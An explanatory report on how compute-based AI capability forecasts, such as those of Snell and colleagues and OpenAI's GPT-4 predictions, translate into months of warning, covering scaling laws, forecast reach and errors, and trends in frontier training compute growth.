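# How much calendar warning compute-based AI capability forecasts give

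## What a compute-multiple forecast says and how it becomes a date

AI language models tend to become more capable when developers use more computing power to train them, and part of this improvement is regular enough to predict. To make a compute-multiple forecast, a forecaster uses this regularity to predict that an ability missing from the existing models they studied will appear in models trained with N times the computing power. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) could in some cases predict an ability in models trained with up to four times the computing power of those they had studied. A company that has to add safeguards, or a government that has to pass rules, needs to know how many months that factor of four represents.

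At the industry's recent pace of compute growth, the compute multiple converts to about ten months. This assumes that growth continues at that rate, and it is the time between two particular events, either of which may not be the event a decision-maker cares about.

### From compute to ability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of a single NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data.

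Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with compute C spent as efficiently as possible, the loss L followed

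$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant that depends on the text and the way it is cut into tokens. The exponent is tiny. Four times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. Later versions, such as the one that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use, add a floor below which the loss cannot go. And *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such law as a local empirical fit and not a theorem. Still, some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is a lot of regularity to work with.

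But people worry about what a model can do, which follows compute much less smoothly than loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance over a long range of compute and then climb. On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then jumped. A forecaster who had seen only the scores before the jump would have had no trend from which to predict it.

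Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, improves steadily. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their emergent tasks the loss was falling while the score still looked random, but they added that this did not let them predict where the score would take off. Snell and colleagues tried a probability-based measure on two standard benchmarks and still found a kink. The dispute has limited importance for warning, because a hidden gradual improvement helps only a forecaster who knows which measure to watch and what value of it corresponds to the dangerous ability.

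Snell and colleagues therefore forecast in two steps. They predict the pretraining loss at which the ability will emerge, then ask how much compute it takes to get there. The first step leans on a finding that Lourie and colleagues call the perplexity-capability correspondence: models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, provided their pretraining data is the same. The second step uses a scaling law. If the most capable model in the study has loss $L_0$ and the ability emerges at a lower loss $E$, a law with exponent α gives

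$$N = \left(\frac{L_0}{E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 0.05, the ratio is raised to the twentieth power, so a 1% error in the predicted loss produces an error of about 22% in the compute estimate.

N is the compute multiple, the factor by which training compute must grow from that of the reference model, with methods held fixed, before the ability should appear. The reference model is the most capable model used to fit the forecast. For example, Wei and colleagues report that Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored above chance. A perfect forecast made from the smaller PaLM would have been a multiple of eight or a little less.

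The condition "with methods held fixed" matters because the compute an ability requires can depend on how a model is built. On the arithmetic test above, Google's LaMDA models began to improve sharply at about 10²³ FLOP, five times the compute that GPT-3 had needed. The true gap may differ because the model sizes in each family were widely spaced, but Wei and colleagues state that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed and can fall with better data. A multiple of four therefore means four times the reference model's compute, for models built the same way.

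### From a multiple to months

Suppose that training compute at the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, grows by a constant factor g every year. If it starts at $C_0$, then after t years it is $C_0 g^t$. The forecast ability should arrive when this equals $N C_0$. The starting level cancels, which leaves $g^t = N$, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the arrival time in years:

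$$t = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g}$$

For N = 4 and g = 5, this is 1.386 / 1.609 = 0.86 years, or about 10.3 months. The period runs from when the frontier is level with the reference model to when a developer finishes training the first model with four times the reference model's compute.

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives the growth rate as fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It also gives the rate as a doubling every 5.2 months, which allows a check without logarithms. A factor of four is two doublings, so it takes 10.4 months, the same answer up to rounding. It would take 12.0 months at fourfold growth a year and 9.3 months at sixfold. Months to arrival for other multiples at these three rates are as follows.

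| Compute multiple N | g = 4 a year | g = 5 a year | g = 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 | 59.8 | 51.5 | 46.3 |

Down a column, the compute multiples grow much faster than the months of warning. A forecast that reaches 1,000 times its reference model's compute goes 250 times further than one that stops at four times, but it gives only five times as many months. This is because frontier compute takes one year to grow fivefold, whether from 1 to 5 times the reference model's compute or from 200 to 1,000 times. Forecasters who want one extra year of warning must therefore extend their reach fivefold, and those who want two extra years must extend it twenty-five-fold.

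The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in N on the date. If the forecast multiple is four and the true multiple is eight, the date is off by one doubling, or 5.2 months. The 1% error in loss from before, which became a 22% error in compute, moves the date by about a month and a half. An error of five months is still half of the ten-month warning that a multiple of four gives.

The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in late May 2020 and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023, a multiple of about 67. For that multiple, the formula gives 31 months at fivefold annual growth and 36 months at fourfold. The actual gap was about 34 months. The growth rates come from data that include both models, so this isn't an independent test, but it suggests that a smooth exponential describes compute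 growth tolerably well over a few years. The comparison also uses release dates, and a model exists for some time before its release.

### Multiple, arrival time and lead time

Three claims about warning sound similar but mean different things. "Four times ahead" is a compute multiple, a ratio with no time in it. "Ten months away" is an arrival time, the calendar time until the first model with the ability exists. "Ten months to prepare" is a usable lead time, which runs from when a forecast reaches a decision-maker to the event they need to be ready for.

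The same compute multiple can give very different lead times, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model on 1 January, and researchers use it as the reference model for a forecast with a multiple of four. If compute grows fivefold a year, the ability arrives around 10 November. The researchers take five months to run and write up their experiments, so a ministry reads the result on 1 June. If the ministry fears theft of the model or risky use inside the company, its deadline is 10 November at the latest, which leaves at most a little over five months. If it fears misuse by the public, and the developer tests the new model for two months before release, it has a little over seven months. Had the study taken eleven months, the lead time to the 10 November deadline would have been negative.

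A lead time is long enough only if it is at least as long as the response time, which is the time it takes to put a given measure into effect. A ministry that needs eight months to bring a rule into force would be late in every version of the example.

The event being forecast may also differ from the one that triggers safeguards. Companies often tie safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said that stronger protections are necessary. One threshold in the AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act instead uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Anyone can work out when a planned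 training run will cross a compute threshold, but knowing in advance when a model will cross a capability threshold requires a forecast. Snell and colleagues predict the point of emergence, where performance first rises above chance, and a model at that point may be well short of the capability threshold. In that case the forecast gives some extra time, though nobody can tell how much without also knowing how steeply the ability climbs.

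### What the basic formula leaves out

The largest omission from the formula's two inputs is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. When developers find better methods, the ability arrives before compute has grown N-fold. Researchers handle this with effective compute, which adjusts training compute for such improvements. Anthropic defines a K-fold rise in effective compute as a performance gain equal to that from training the baseline model with K times more compute. Yearly growth factors multiply, so in an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a threefold rise in compute and a threefold rise in efficiency make a ninefold rise in effective compute. Heim and Koessler caution that effective compute is only meaningful relative to a chosen measure of performance, and that researchers have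 not agreed on which one to use.

A forecast fitted to pretraining loss also leaves out post-training gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, giving a model tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. These gains can make an ability appear earlier without a new pretraining run.

The figures in the table also depend on g staying constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030, and a slowdown would lengthen every figure. AI systems that speed up AI research would shorten the wait even at constant g, because better methods would be found sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little agreement among experts on whether progress will level off or accelerate. Even if compute grows steadily on average, developers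 train frontier models in separate large runs, so the first model past the N-fold mark can come months after the trend line gets there, or overshoot the mark.

The formula also counts time from the point when frontier models use the same compute as the reference model. Researchers outside the large companies usually work with smaller open models, and the multiple has to be divided by any compute lead the frontier already has over the reference model. If the frontier already uses at least N times the reference model's compute, the arrival time is zero or negative, and the forecast describes something that may already exist.

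Finally, N is itself an estimate. Heim and Koessler describe compute as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. An ability can therefore appear well before compute reaches the forecast multiple, or still be absent when it does. Converting N to a date by dividing one logarithm by another does not reduce that uncertainty.

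## How far ahead capability forecasts have reached

The examples so far use a compute multiple of four, which is close to the best result of a single experiment. On another task, the same experiment's multiple was less than two. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives ten months of warning for a multiple of four and more than four years for a multiple of a thousand, though nobody had four years' warning of GPT-4. How much warning a multiple gives depends on what the forecaster predicted, which models the forecast started from, and how far behind the frontier those models were.

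### Predicting an ability that no available model has

When models score no better than chance, a forecaster has no trend to extend, so Snell and colleagues create one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models' scores follow the same curve as ordinary models' scores, flat at first and then rising, but the rise begins at a weaker model. The more examples the models train on, the earlier it begins. A user can also reach the ability early by fine-tuning a model. The procedure has four steps.

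1. Collect checkpoints, which are copies of a small model saved at different points in its training. All of them score at about chance on the task, and each has a known pretraining loss $L$.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint several times, each time on a different number of examples $D$, and measure the score.
3. Fit one bent line to all the scores: $\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B$. The score stays at $B$ until the loss falls below $E(D)$, the point of emergence, and then climbs with slope $A$. The point of emergence moves with the amount of data according to $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.
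4. Set $D$ to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning, which researchers call the few-shot case.

The models came from OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted the line to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, the last trained on about a trillion tokens, and held out the two larger models to test the forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. When they used all the small model's checkpoints, the forecasts succeeded on all four benchmarks.

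To test how far ahead the method could predict, the researchers removed the latest checkpoints one by one and repeated the forecast each time. The reach in the table is the compute of the earliest model with the ability, divided by the compute of the best checkpoint used in the furthest forecast that still passed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reach | Error of that forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
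| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3× | 0.076 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 3.9× | 0.044 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3× | 0.026 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9× | 0.003 |

Past these limits the forecasts failed abruptly. On MMLU, removing one more checkpoint raised the error from 0.076 nats to 0.664. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised it from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the forecast useless. The method's 90% uncertainty range widened from about 0.06 nats to more than 0.9, but the true value still lay at least 0.858 nats outside it. A forecaster working on an ability that no model has yet shown could have seen from the width that the forecast was unreliable, but not that the true value lay outside the range.

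The GSM8K figure is also somewhat generous. The forecast narrowly missed with three checkpoints removed, at 0.110 nats, but passed again with four removed. Snell and colleagues count the furthest pass and attribute the miss to noise, which is plausible given how narrow it was. If only an unbroken run of passes counted, the reach would be about 1.3.

The forecasts could be scored because all four abilities had already emerged in larger open models. A real forecast must also allow for the possibility that the ability never appears, whereas the bent line assumes that a bend exists. The study comes closest to a real forecast with APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest actual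 model has 70 billion. Since every LLaMA 2 model trained on the same two trillion tokens, compute rises in proportion to parameters, and the forecast multiple is 4.6, with a range of 3.6 to 7.1. A second method of estimating the uncertainty raised the top of the range to 830 billion parameters, or twelve times the compute. Nobody can check the prediction unless Meta trains a bigger model on the same data.

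### What an error in loss costs in compute

A tolerance of 0.1 nats sounds strict, but compute is very sensitive to loss. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, with its exponent of 0.05, a forecast that puts the point of emergence at $E + \delta$ when it is really at $E$ gets the compute wrong by a factor of

$$\frac{C_{\text{true}}}{C_{\text{forecast}}} = \left(\frac{E + \delta}{E}\right)^{20}$$

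On MMLU, the ability actually appeared at a loss of 1.814 nats. If a forecast is 0.1 nats too high, the ability needs $(1.914/1.814)^{20}$, or 2.9, times as much compute as predicted. If it is 0.1 nats too low, the forecast overestimates the compute needed by a factor of 3.1. A forecast that the ability needs four times as much compute can therefore count as successful when the true multiple is anywhere from 1.3 to 12. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months, and the fourfold horizon is only ten months.

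This conversion is rough because the exponent comes from other models trained on other text, but the LLaMA 2 losses that Snell and colleagues read off Meta's published curves give a similar result. The 34-billion-parameter model used 2.6 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, and its loss was 0.1 nats lower (1.575 compared with 1.675).

The actual errors were smaller than the tolerance. By the same power law, the errors in the table correspond to compute factors of about 2.3 on MMLU, 1.6 on GSM8K, 1.3 on CoLA and close to 1 on CommonsenseQA. The direction of the error also matters, because an early forecast causes some premature preparation, while a late one uses up the warning. When the fit included all the checkpoints, three of the four forecasts were early. The CoLA forecast was late by a factor of two, on a task where the method could forecast only about twofold ahead.

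### Why a thousandfold forecast gave so little warning

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to small models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This forecast relied on a power law for the average of $-\log(\text{pass rate})$, where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

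These results are impressive, but they concern an ability that the small models already had. The fit used only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so OpenAI was predicting how much better GPT-4 would be at solving them. Snell and colleagues were predicting when models would begin to do something they could not do at all, and they say that their fourfold reach falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold one.

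The kind of forecast a regulator needs depends on the capability threshold. If the threshold is a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, and small models already succeed once in ten thousand attempts, the long-range method may apply. It requires a test sensitive enough to detect those rare successes, but many tests of dangerous abilities can't easily be repeated that many times.

The timing of the forecasts limits the warning even more. OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after GPT-4's training run started and registered the HumanEval predictions before the run ended. OpenAI therefore had at most the rest of the training run plus the time before release as warning. The public read about the forecasts in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and so got no warning from them.

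OpenAI had enough hardware to make the small runs years earlier. It has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 had used in 2020. The extrapolation only works, however, if the small models use the same methods as the large one, so a developer has to settle on those methods before making the small runs. Small runs made in 2020 would have predicted the performance of a GPT-4 built with 2020 methods.

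Outsiders without access to such runs did worse. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, a forecaster's review of their own attempt on the forum LessWrong, gives a prediction of 79.4% on MMLU, derived from an estimate of the model's loss. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, so the forecast captured a little over half of the improvement. Some abilities did not move in the expected direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been getting worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

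### Distance from the reference model and from the frontier

Two different ratios are easily confused here. The distance from the reference model is the compute multiple N. The distance from the frontier divides the compute at which the ability should appear by the compute of the frontier model instead:

$$N_{\text{frontier}} = \frac{C_{\text{ability}}}{C_{\text{frontier}}} = N \times \frac{C_{\text{reference}}}{C_{\text{frontier}}}$$

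Only the distance from the frontier says anything about how long the world has to wait.

| Forecast | Compute of reference model (FLOP) | Compute for the ability (FLOP) | Frontier compute (FLOP) | Distance from reference | Distance from frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Snell and colleagues | about 10²² | about 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 | 1/400 |
| APPS, Snell and colleagues | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 | 1/5 |
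| HumanEval, OpenAI | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 8 |

The first two rows use GPT-4 as the frontier, which if anything understates the frontier, since the study came out about 20 months after GPT-4. The third uses the larger PaLM model, Google's biggest before GPT-4. The two fourfold forecasts describe compute levels that the frontier had already passed, in one case by a factor of 400. GPT-4 also already had abilities of the kind being forecast. Besides its MMLU score, it solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems and 21 of 80 medium ones on the practice site LeetCode. Measured from the frontier, the thousandfold forecast shrinks to eightfold, and even this overstates the warning, because the training run had begun by then.

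Snell and colleagues needed old, open models to check their forecasts, so this doesn't count against their method. If a company applied it to its own newest model, the reference model would be at the frontier and the two distances would be equal. That would take considerable resources, since the MMLU forecast used 78 fine-tuning runs on a small model. However, Snell and colleagues found that in some cases a forecast from far fewer runs was nearly as good.

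### Forecasts built from other people's models

Researchers outside the large companies can rarely afford to train a series of models, but they can test models that others have released. These models are hard to compare by compute alone, because developers get different amounts of ability out of the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by relating compute to a measure of general capability, then using that measure to predict a specific ability.

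They took the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying numbers that would account for most of the differences. A single number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Their model then has two parts:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(\text{score}_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

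In the first, the capabilities $S_m$ of a model $m$ rise linearly with the logarithm of its training compute $C_m$, at a rate that depends on its family $f$. In the second, the score on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in those capabilities, and the curve is the same for all families.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used for the smallest LLaMA 2 model, and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the scores followed a smooth curve and the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also registered predictions for future models, and by September they could test those predictions on 20 new models. The largest was Meta's Llama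 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Training it on only as many tokens as LLaMA 2 would still have taken nearly 60 times the cutoff compute.

Registering the curves in advance makes this a stronger test than most. But the prediction for Llama 3.1 uses that model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. Forecasting an unbuilt model requires the first equation with the right $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which are specific to each model family. The fits also included some models that already scored slightly above chance, so this is an easier problem than the one Snell and colleagues tackled.

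The method does establish that different abilities are correlated. Ruan and colleagues used only weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require many steps of action, although they held back just one or two models per benchmark to test their predictions. Someone who can forecast general capability can then use that forecast to predict a more specific ability.

### Forecasts by date

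Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use this idea to predict scores by calendar date, without the compute multiple. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The most accurate method estimated general capability from release date, then the benchmark score from general capability, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. Starting from compute instead raised the error to about 10.5 points, probably because release date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

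For their forecasts of AI agents, Pimpale and colleagues measured general capability by Elo rating, which is calculated from users' choices between two models' answers. This method had a typical error of 9.5 points, and the ratings were available for almost every frontier model. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the amount of effort people put into the tools, prompts and software around a model.

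| Benchmark | What it tests | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The high-elicitation forecast, made less than a year ahead, was fairly accurate. It was six points too high, an error well within the range that the earlier tests had suggested. The score is a poor test of the low-elicitation forecast, which is for models in a deliberately plain set-up.

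Uncertainty grows quickly when forecasting the date a model will reach a given score. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, it was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An official preparing for the RE-Bench result would have had months at most if it came at the early end of the interval, and eight years if it came at the late end.

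Pimpale and colleagues fit a trend over time to the best models of each period, so their date-based forecast has no gap between reference model and frontier. But this approach assumes that everything behind past progress will continue at the same combined rate. They note that their data come almost entirely from models that improved through pretraining, and that models trained to reason at length before answering might progress faster than the forecast.

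### When the relationships stop holding

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far such extrapolations can reach before they fail. The target was a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, trained with about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasts of its pass rate on one benchmark were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's training compute. With smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. This hundredfold reach is a tenth of what OpenAI reported for HumanEval, and in both cases smaller models related to the target already had the ability being forecast.

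*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), identifies two limits on forecasts besides range. First, loss usually predicts ability, but it can completely fail to do so when the test material differs from the training data. Second, some jumps in ability depend on chance. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability that the next model will have such an ability.

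Changing the training data can also shift the point of emergence. OpenLLaMA's second series of models differs from the first mainly in its data. Snell and colleagues found that the second series began to succeed on MMLU at a loss of 2.318 nats, measured on a common sample of text, while the first did so only once its loss had fallen to 2.226. Their method correctly predicted which series would succeed first, but it needed checkpoints from both. A forecast fitted to the first series alone would not have applied to the second.

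Developers keep changing their data and methods, so a forecast should get worse as its reference models age. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) measures this for a related problem, estimating how capable a new model is from the way it solves easy questions that all models get right. In the study's best method, an older model reads pairs of correct solutions and picks the one from the more capable model. The method then converts these choices into a position on a capability scale, using reference models whose positions are known.

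The study applied the method to models released in early 2026, using progressively older reference models. On science questions, the mean squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 0.47 with references from early 2025. With references from 2023 it was 10.39, a typical error of 3.2 units on the capability scale, which is more than the roughly 2.7 units between GPT-4 and the best early-2026 model in the study. When the references dated from early 2024 or before, the method did no better than assigning every new model the references' average capability.

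This exercise measured models that already existed, and only on science questions. The judge was as old as the references, so weak judges may account for part of the error, but two further results suggest that they do not account for all of it. When the researchers kept the references fixed and varied the target, the error was larger for models two half-year periods away than for models one period away, whether they were older or newer. Among targets one period ahead, the error did not grow with how far they surpassed the best reference. How differently the models were made seems to matter more than how much stronger they are. For compute-multiple forecasts, this means an old reference model is a problem even if someone correctly adjusts for how far the frontier has moved.

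The method also failed on the first reasoning models, in early 2025, even with references only one period old. On mathematics, judges from late 2024 estimated three conventional models with a mean squared error of 0.24, but for five reasoning models the error was 6.20. They placed the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error, to 3.37. Underestimates like these shorten the warning a forecast gives, and no compute multiple would have included the change in training methods that caused them.

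## How fast training compute grows

The ten-month figure for a fourfold multiple assumes that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. That rate fits the years from 2020 to early 2025 fairly well. It is hard to say whether it still held in 2026, because the developers of the largest models mostly keep their training compute secret.

### Where the fivefold figure comes from

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models and estimates the training compute of each one where it can. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can calculate the estimate at six operations per parameter per token. Much less information is available for some closed models. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but the result is a poor input to a capability forecast because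 it is based on the same assumed link between compute and ability that the forecast relies on.

Epoch AI measured growth at the frontier by taking the language models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released and fitting a line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date. A single straight line fitted badly because compute grew unusually fast until about mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Language models had started small and spent several years catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. From then until May 2024, their compute grew 5.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Compute takes 14.7 months to grow fourfold at the low end of that interval and 8.4 months at the high end.

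Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows training compute growing fivefold a year. It now tracks the five largest models and shows total growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The interval covers only statistical noise, and the growth estimate depends about as much on which models and years are included. Training compute for frontier models of all kinds grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018. For the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind it grew about fivefold a year, and for Meta's about sevenfold, although these estimates cover longer periods and the range for OpenAI runs from threefold to tenfold. Epoch AI also checked what a forecaster would have found just before GPT-3's release. Training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, so a fourfold increase would have taken 14 months at the first rate and 9 months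 at the second. Forecasters today also have to choose between trends without knowing which will continue.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute in a training run is the product of the number of chips (n), the speed of each chip (s), the fraction of that speed the run achieves (u), and the length of the run (T).

$$C = n \times s \times u \times T$$

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the three main components, using frontier models since 2018.

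| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to only 3.6-fold a year, mainly because of missing data. Epoch AI knows the run length but not the chip count for some models, and the chip count but not the run length for others. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which agrees with the direct measurement. The fraction of chip speed achieved may have risen by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

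On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplied components into a sum, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplying the chip-count and chip-speed trends gives growth of 2.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) independently found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew at a similar rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew faster than that largely because developers ran the machines for longer.

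The cost of a frontier training run has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the growth in training compute comes from improvements in performance per dollar, which has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

### Why compute arrives in jumps

A growth rate describes the trend across many models. Each developer's training compute rises in large steps rather than by 5% every fortnight, because developers build or rent a cluster, train one large model on it, and then move to a much bigger cluster.

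A hypothetical lab has just trained a model for three months on the equivalent of 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lab plans to train its next model for six months on a cluster five times larger, which will take ten times the compute. Researchers have used the finished model as their reference model and forecast that three abilities will appear at two, four and ten times its compute. The table gives the number of months from the day the lab finished the first model until it has each ability.

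| Compute multiple | Smooth fivefold growth | New cluster ready after 2 months | New cluster ready after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 8 | 18 |

All three abilities arrive in the same model. If the cluster is ready early, warning shrinks by more than two months for the fourfold forecast and by nine months for the tenfold forecast. If the cluster is ready late, the lab finishes the tenfold model close to the trend, and the two nearer abilities arrive later than the formula predicts.

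In the late case, the lab's best model after twelve months is still the old one, so a forecaster who starts counting then would expect the fourfold ability in ten months. The actual wait is six months, because the new cluster is ready and the run is about to begin. The ability may even appear before the run ends, since a copy of the model saved 40% of the way through will already have used four times the compute. A long gap without a bigger model therefore doesn't mean that plenty of time is left. The new model will also be well past the fourfold mark when it arrives, so its ability may be much stronger than the first signs that the researchers forecast.

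Training compute grows somewhat more smoothly across the frontier as a whole than at any single lab, because labs scale up on different schedules. But labs depend on the same chip generations, which tends to bunch their jumps together. For example, performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over. A company planning safeguards for its own models also still faces the jumps in its own compute.

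Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) that the largest pretraining run will use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. These are informed guesses from chip deliveries and power capacity, because no developer has disclosed the figures. Compute would grow about fifteenfold from 2026 to 2028 and elevenfold from 2028 to 2031, so in either period a single generation would go beyond a forecast that covers a tenfold increase. The estimates also imply slower growth, at about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year after that.

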